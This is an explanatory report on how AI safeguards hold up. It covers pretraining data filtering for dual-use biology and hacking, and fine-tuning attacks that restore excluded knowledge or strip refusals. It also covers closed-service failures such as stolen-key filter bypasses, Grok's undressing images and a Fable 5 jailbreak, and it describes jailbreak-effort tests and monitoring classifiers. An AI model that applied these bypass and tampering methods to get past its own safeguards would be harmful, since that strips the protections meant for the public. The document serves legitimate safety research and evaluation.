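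Resistance to fine-tuning would not be enough by itself. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that newer safeguards, including one designed to make the model collapse, remain brittle under kinds of tampering that take fewer resources and involve no training.

No outside test published in 2026 seems to have found a defence that protects a refusal-trained model against deliberate tampering while leaving it fully useful. Both the defences and the tests are still improving. *TamperTest*, another new framework, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which makes it harder to overlook a defence that fails partway through. Casper and colleagues suggest that defences might last longer if developers applied them during pretraining or trained against a wider range of attacks. Data exclusion is meant to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge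 to revive, though *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes how much resistance this adds.

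## Deep Ignorance: language models trained without dual-use biology

The most thorough public test of data exclusion in a language model is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025. The team came from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open models. They trained several language models from scratch without most of the available text on "dual-use" biology, which can help both medicine and the making of biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models the excluded material.

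Few groups outside AI companies can afford such an experiment. The computing contract for this project's main training runs cost $476,000. AI companies have the money, but Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, called them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She said this was because they want to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright trouble.

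### A filter in two stages

The main training data consisted of about 410 million web documents, too many for a large language model to read at a reasonable cost. The researchers therefore began with a keyword check, which ordinary processors can run very cheaply. They had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the topics they wanted to exclude, and kept 6,178 terms fairly specific to those topics. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of them.

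In one test, the keyword check caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A news story about a vaccine trial, for example, can easily contain two of the terms.

A second stage can keep some of this harmless text from being removed. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each flagged document, and the filter removes only those that score above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold very low because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones.

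Deep Ignorance estimates that building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data added 0.83% to the computation for training one model. The filter's share of GPU time seems to have been larger. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs and training took about five days on 128, so filtering took nearly a fifth as much GPU time as training, though the GPUs may have been idle for part of the filtering run. A developer only has to filter the data once, however many models it trains on the result.

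The models trained in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and examples of following instructions. The "strong filter" uses only the keyword check and removes everything it flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak filter" treats the first phase the same way but applies both stages to the second, where it removes 4.96%. The researchers replaced those documents with flagged documents that the second stage had cleared, so that the model would still see about as much science.

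### The models and the exam

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters. One, the unfiltered baseline, trained on the complete data. Since only the data differed, any difference between it and a filtered model should come from the filter. The researchers also gave some models circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes chosen topics.

As a proxy measure, Deep Ignorance used a public multiple-choice exam with four possible answers to each question. Experts wrote it to cover knowledge that is close to what a biological weapon would require but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, while blind guessing would score 25%. To find the questions that reward such tricks, the researchers showed three other language models the possible answers without the questions. All three chose correctly on 405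 of the 1,273 questions, so the researchers dropped these and kept the other 868.

Deep Ignorance also introduces a second version of the exam, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the possible answers together. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. This prevents a model from improving its score by comparing the options.

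### Scores before any tampering

The table gives scores on both versions of the exam (lower is better) and on tests of general ability (higher is better). MMLU is a widely used test covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training data | Exam, answers side by side | Exam, answers separate | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
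|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at about chance when the test presented each answer separately, but above chance when it listed the answers together. In the second format, the matching unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance. The weak filter removed half of that lead, and the strong filter removed about two-fifths. Some of the remaining lead may come from knowledge of ordinary biology, and some may come from skilful guessing on questions that the researchers' check missed.

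The filtered models could also have scored lower because the filter had removed exam-like text, making them worse at the exam format. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered twin and a filtered model on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities, which is a fair reading of the averages, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is hardly evidence that filtering makes a model more capable. In EleutherAI's summary of the work, they write that they were surprised how little harm came from removing nearly a tenth of the documents. They now think developers are more likely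 to filter too little than too much.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the excluded topics, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. A run took around 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours for the model's original training. The exam's questions came from the same kind of papers, so the fine-tuning was close to training the models specifically for the exam.

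The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to its undefended score early in the fine-tuning. The filtered models improved too, but they still scored below the unfiltered twin at the end. These results are the basis for the claim that filtering resists tampering more than ten times as well as defences added after training. The longest attack in the earlier dual-use biology studies that the researchers compared with their own lasted 3,000 steps.

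The experiment ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure doesn't show when the protection would give way or how long a full recovery would take. The models did learn something in that time. The team describes the filtered models as tamper-resistant rather than "tamper-robust" because it doesn't expect them to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the excluded topics, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same training. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, whereas such fine-tuning often accidentally undoes refusal training and concept erasure.

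Altering a model's internal signals while it ran was a surprisingly effective attack. It raised the filtered models' scores when the answer choices were shown together, but not when they were shown separately. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out general strategies for multiple-choice exams. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted it better than models with either one alone.

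O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount". They place more hope in the difficulty of finding the right text, since the exam and its accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but the researchers don't know how good it would have to be. An attacker who needed only a rough collection would spend much less.

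The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite papers on the excluded topics with incorrect details, then mixed the results into the second phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on one version of the exam but tended to raise scores on other tests. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

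### Handing the model what it lacks

A user can also get around a filter by putting the missing knowledge in the prompt or letting a search tool fetch it. To measure how well this works, the researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the relevant abstract.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstract, so that defence makes up for this weakness in filtering until someone removes it by fine-tuning. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, all the defences failed, separately and combined.

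*Deep Ignorance* argued in a footnote that the model would add little for someone who can search for dangerous information, because that person could simply read it. O'Brien (2026) has since abandoned this argument, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that it relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien already knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same logic, a model that can work through a long technical project might help someone who already has all the papers.

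The same weakness can be useful to the provider of a closed model, who could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted customers.

### What a small model and an exam can tell us

The models were weak, even for 2025. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered version scored 43%, while Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial model. The researchers didn't train their models to hold a conversation, and the main web data was in English. A developer with data in dozens of languages would need a filter that works in all of them.

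Filtering may also be less effective for larger models. They tend to learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses could matter more. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and add that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of an expensive training run. A reader of O'Brien's posts worried that a sufficiently capable model could work out the excluded facts from the general chemistry and physics still in its training data, but conceded that current models had been poor at this kind of invention. A filter probably couldn't prevent this without removing much of the science that makes the model useful.

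The exam also doesn't measure harm, because a model could pass it and still be little help to someone in a laboratory, where success may depend on interpreting images, using other software or practical skill. A low score is more informative, since a model that lacks the background knowledge probably lacks the other abilities too, but a different question or a better attack might still have drawn more out of the model.

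### Facts and behaviour

Other teams had tried filtering toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data. Two 2025 studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, found that models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models that had seen the harmful text. They suggested that a model has to learn what bad behaviour looks like in order to avoid it.

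O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering only slightly changed how well the models resisted harmful fine-tuning. The filtered model was also much more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

The researchers explain the contrast with biology by distinguishing knowledge from "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Explaining a laboratory method correctly requires precise facts, which appear in a small fraction of documents that a filter can find. Insulting someone or agreeing to a request requires only things that are common in ordinary text. Even if a filter removes most insults, the model will still learn the words and the idea of being unkind, and a few examples are enough to teach it to combine them.

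This hypothesis has modest support, and the researchers warn against assuming that results from such small models apply to the largest ones. It does fit the experiments on refusal training, in which ten examples were enough to change how a model behaved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts the same general pattern. But many abilities fall between the two. Finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear whether filtering can separate them.

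### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the text lowered the score on a harmful-knowledge exam from the same series from 33.7% to 30.8%; random guessing would score 25%. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

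The drop from 33.7% to 30.8% is a third of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. On their own full exam, including the questions that can be answered with tricks, O'Brien and colleagues removed between 42% and 46% of the lead. The two results are therefore closer than the raw scores and the phrase "near chance" suggest, though the models and subjects differed.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. The most accurate, a large model given written instructions, was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the instructions worked on the artificial test documents but were less suited to real web pages.

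They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether the protection would survive an open release. OpenAI also reported filtering the data for its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues say the company found the filter ineffective.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's study of medical text, published in January 2026, came closest to testing how filtering changes with scale. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Besides removing whole documents, they tried removing single tokens, so that a page about farming would lose its sentence on animal viruses but keep the rest. For the same loss of biology knowledge, removing tokens reduced the models' medical knowledge more than removing documents did.

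Token filtering and document filtering both reduced medical ability more as the models grew. In their largest model, Rathi and Radford measured a 7,000-fold compute slowdown from token filtering, but only about 30-fold from document filtering. However, larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training.

Their fine-tuning attacks gave a weaker result for document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*. After document filtering, restoring medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens as with a leading unlearning method. After the best form of token filtering, it took 13 times as many as with that unlearning method.

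Token filtering also made it easier to train models to refuse afterwards. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others, the best token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

### A much lower figure

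Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) reported in *DETER* that a small amount of fine-tuning undid document filtering in their own models. They again used medicine as a proxy, removing documents that made up 20% of the training tokens. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after fine-tuning on 3,000 times as many tokens.

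The two results probably differ mainly because the teams measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. A model can make much of that progress by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. Answering specialist questions correctly requires particular facts, and a hundred thousand tokens contain few of them. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models, a broader subject and a different filter. Still, these results don't justify treating 300 million tokens as a general property of data exclusion.

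Glarou and Jaggi propose a way to make the exclusion last longer. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps on the filtered data, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens in the largest model, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. Applying an unlearning method to the finished filtered model raised the number only to 150,000 tokens. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model. The treated model did slightly worse on general and biology questions than one with filtering alone. Two million tokens is still a small obstacle, and nobody has yet tried the method on a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

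### Removable knowledge

Several teams have tried to get the benefits of filtering without discarding the data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The model gets an extra group of artificial neurons for each sensitive field, such as virology. When it trains on virology text, only the virology group learns, and the developer can later delete that group. One training run with four sensitive fields yields 16 possible models, depending on which groups the developer keeps.

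In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering and resisted a small amount of fine-tuning about equally well. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its products, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that, with an earlier method of this kind, some of the removed biology seemed to return easily under fine-tuning, while a substantial part came back slowly. As with the image models that keep unsafe knowledge in a separate branch, the method protects an open release only if the developer leaves the sensitive groups out of the published file.

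### Filtering in a leading open model

By autumn 2026, at least one major developer of open models had adopted filtering as a safety measure. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it calls its most capable open-weight model. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same Reuters report, adds that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by 4 November.

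On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It still did better than the company's previous model, so the filter slowed the growth of this ability but didn't reverse it. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the gap fine-tuning would close. Hacking ability may be especially hard to filter out, because Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming.

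O'Brien called those results "pretty weak" and worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. O'Brien also fears that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture", and would now put more weight on its finding that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable. Open models would need a defence that keeps them from learning the excluded material later and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. O'Brien thinks this will take new science, because scaling up known techniques is unlikely to be enough.

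## Closed services: how their filters fail and how they are repaired

The provider of a closed model can change its system-level safeguards after release, but these safeguards also fail, sometimes badly. Between 2024 and 2026, criminals used stolen access to make abusive images on Microsoft's servers, xAI's chatbot Grok generated undressed images of real people for anyone who asked, and a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

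### Protections around a hosted model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an unusually full set of system-level safeguards. OpenAI needed them because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without a person guiding each step. The company trains the model to refuse and also runs a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower model then compares the flagged answers with OpenAI's rules and blocks the most dangerous. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal signals while it writes. If these signals point to harmful output, the system holds back the text until a separate check has finished.

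OpenAI also monitors accounts. If a customer keeps asking for help with attacks, the company can make the model refuse more, withdraw its riskiest abilities, or suspend or ban the account. A business that builds an app on Astra can label requests with a code for each of its own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the app's other users.

OpenAI can also loosen the rules for people it has vetted. In a test of writing code that demonstrates a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the ordinary settings and 92% under the settings for approved security professionals. The model has the ability under both settings, so this protection lasts only while OpenAI controls who uses the model and how.

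### Stolen access to Microsoft's image service

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through its Azure cloud service. Each customer's software identifies itself with a secret key. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that thieves were using customers' keys to make prohibited content. They had collected the keys from public websites.

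The keys let outsiders pass as paying customers, and special software got their requests past the content filters, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them (often for payment), and users who made the pictures. Microsoft alleges that the network produced thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit.

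Microsoft revoked the stolen access after finding the abuse, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft takes legal measures against ten for using DALL-E AI*. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, its first lawsuit to stop people from making harmful AI content. The court unsealed the complaint in January, and Microsoft then named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

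Microsoft sued more than four months after discovering the network, which may have been active for some time before that. Banning accounts works poorly against this kind of abuse because the accounts belong to innocent customers. Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys, but that didn't stop anyone from looking for new ones. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada acknowledges on the company's behalf that criminals are persistent and keep changing their methods.

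Being a closed provider gave Microsoft a strong legal position. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against breaking into computers. The developer of an open-weight model would struggle to use that law against someone who modifies a downloaded copy, because that person works entirely on their own machine.

Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them further, according to a copy of its statement in the AI Incident Database. No court could take back the images, and Microsoft could do little about people who had already saved them.

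### Grok's pictures of undressed people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025, users were getting it to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) describes the requests as simple text prompts. Users did not need stolen keys or a jailbreak to get past whatever safeguards Grok had.

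Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, who later studied Hugging Face's Spaces, examined the results using 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Minimal attire can include a harmless beach picture, so 53% is not the share of images that were abusive. The problem was still easy to find, since an outside researcher needed only public posts.

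Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and set a deadline of 9 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), the day a nationwide restriction on Grok took effect in Malaysia. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to prevent the Grok account from making intimate images of people. If those measures worked, the failure lasted at least three weeks, counting from the first day of Bouchaud's sample.

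X could have made the same change in December. It had access to both its users' requests and the pictures, but it seems to have restricted the tool only after governments intervened. Before that, it had promised to suspend accounts that used Grok to make illegal images of this kind and to report harmful outputs to the police, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Those steps punish users after the company's own system has made the pictures. Musk said critics wanted an excuse for censorship.

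The announced repair was also limited. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop Grok from undressing real people in images in places where this is illegal. A closed provider can apply a rule everywhere at once, but it may choose to do so only where the law requires it.

Ofcom called the measures welcome but kept its investigation open. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The UK Information Commissioner also began an investigation, according to CMS' *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. These regulators can demand information from X that the public can't see. Ofcom refused a freedom-of-information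 request for X's answers, citing an absolute exemption.

X could delete posts from its own network, but not the copies that people had saved or shared elsewhere, so the repair came too late for people whose pictures had already spread.

### One model, two products

Anthropic began with much tighter control, giving its Mythos Preview model only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a successor as two products, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which lacked the restrictions on hacking.

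Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager saying that the company was "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific work would also go to the weaker model.

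Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This leaves a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach material that isn't very dangerous. The company also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' services, to detect attacks spread over many conversations.

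An open release can't offer two levels of access like this, because everyone downloads the same parameters. But vetted access fails if someone who hasn't been vetted gets in. VKTR links to a report that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall's company sells a tool for such tests, and the counts don't show how much each jailbreak lets a user do, but they are consistent with Anthropic's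 claim that the new model was harder to break.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code that exploited one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

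Anthropic, which wanted its product back, argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the danger was small. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

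Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The flawed version had been publicly available for about three days, while the interruption lasted 19. Fixing a closed model can therefore harm its legitimate users more than the flaw did, at least if Anthropic is right that this flaw was minor.

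On 7 August Anthropic loosened another safeguard. In tests, the update reduced the number of biology conversations passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Both changes took effect without users having to download anything. Anthropic could not retract answers that users had already received, but if it finds a new jailbreak, it can search the traffic it still stores for earlier uses.

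Closed services' filters can still miss serious misuse. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited a revelation from the previous month that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

### The effort a jailbreak takes

AISI has tested many closed models by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered prohibited questions about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

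Filters had nevertheless become harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, to break the later one. AISI expects that a beginner would need far longer.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, so these figures shouldn't be applied to other subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Some recent closed systems still fell to simple, widely known jailbreaks. AISI could break open-weight models much faster than the best-defended closed ones, but about as fast as the weaker closed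 services.

A more capable model isn't automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. How much money and effort the company puts into its defences seems to matter most.

Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts took six hours that spring to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every harmful hacking request OpenAI supplied. This is close to the seven hours for the earlier biology test, but the tests covered different subjects, so the comparison doesn't show whether defences had stopped improving.

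OpenAI then used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing the next model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone still found one that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

The next model, Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that program's attacks. The test also left out the filters around the model, which would stop some of the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse.

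With those filters in place, four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the finished system with more ordinary requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Some of the answers counted as failures may have been of little use to an attacker, but the result shows that a filter can miss requests even when nobody tries to trick it.

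No closed system tested in public has been shown to resist all jailbreaks, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects to eliminate them. Both companies aim to make attacks slow enough to detect, so that they can ban an attacker or block a jailbreak before it does much harm.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Customers who fine-tune a closed model on the provider's servers can undo its refusal training, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The provider can mix in safety examples, screen the uploaded data and reject suspicious jobs, or test the new version before the customer gets it. Screening can fail because harmless data can weaken refusals too. Testing may catch damage that screening missed, but only if it includes the kinds of requests the model no longer refuses.

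The provider can also keep running its output classifiers on the customised model. The customer's training doesn't change these separate programs, so they can still block dangerous answers after the model has stopped refusing. Some classifiers that read the model's internal signals may be less accurate, because fine-tuning could presumably alter those signals. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because the signals differ between models.

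AISI warns that fine-tuning access may add weaknesses that are "difficult to mitigate". A provider that can't control these weaknesses can withdraw a customised model or stop offering the service. These options are an advantage over an open release, but they don't strengthen the customised model's own refusals.

### Reporting a flaw and checking the repair

A provider can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies often make it needlessly difficult for outsiders to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but usually require researchers to sign agreements that stop them from discussing what they found, even after it has been fixed.

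In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that its model would explain how to build a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The pictures of undressed people that appeared soon afterwards were a different problem, but in both cases xAI had been given a chance to act or could have seen the evidence itself. Gleave's organisation tests models for AI companies, so it has an interest in closer cooperation with outside testers. The email is still a good example of a repair that depends on the provider's willingness to consider outside reports.

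Pressure can improve how companies handle jailbreaks. After the government's order, Anthropic opened a programme that lets people report hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious these jailbreaks are. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale should make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious report, although companies could still disagree about the score.

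Outsiders also can't easily see what a closed provider has changed. Anthropic told users when it passed a question from Fable 5 to a weaker model, but it planned to hide another safeguard, which would make Fable 5 worse at helping people develop competing AI systems. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A customer who got a poor answer might not know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had deliberately weakened it.

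Outsiders can freely re-test an open-weight model's defences, as Qi and colleagues did, but they need the provider's cooperation to test a closed service, or at least its permission to keep trying. Even AISI, which works closely with the leading companies, could not verify how well OpenAI's final repair to GPT-5.5 worked.

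## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing as if the safeguards were already gone

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Developers have often estimated the danger of a release by counting how many harmful requests the finished model refuses, which measures only the model as published. Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss language models on 5 August 2025, it fine-tuned them for harm itself, on the assumption that someone else would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and say that the results contributed to the company's decision to release the models.

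### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They made one version that no longer refused requests, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Only removing a model's refusals takes far fewer resources.

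OpenAI measured the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on abilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but the researchers left out that category because gpt-oss was far below the High level in it and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

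OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. For comparison, the researchers used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High in both fields, and three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

### How the altered model performed

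In biology, the altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it scored one point higher. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, its average was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's. SecureBio also did a wider assessment, which included testing by hand, and found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

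Refusal counts can mislead readers about what a model is able to do. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model, which no longer refused, scored above the expert level of about 20%.

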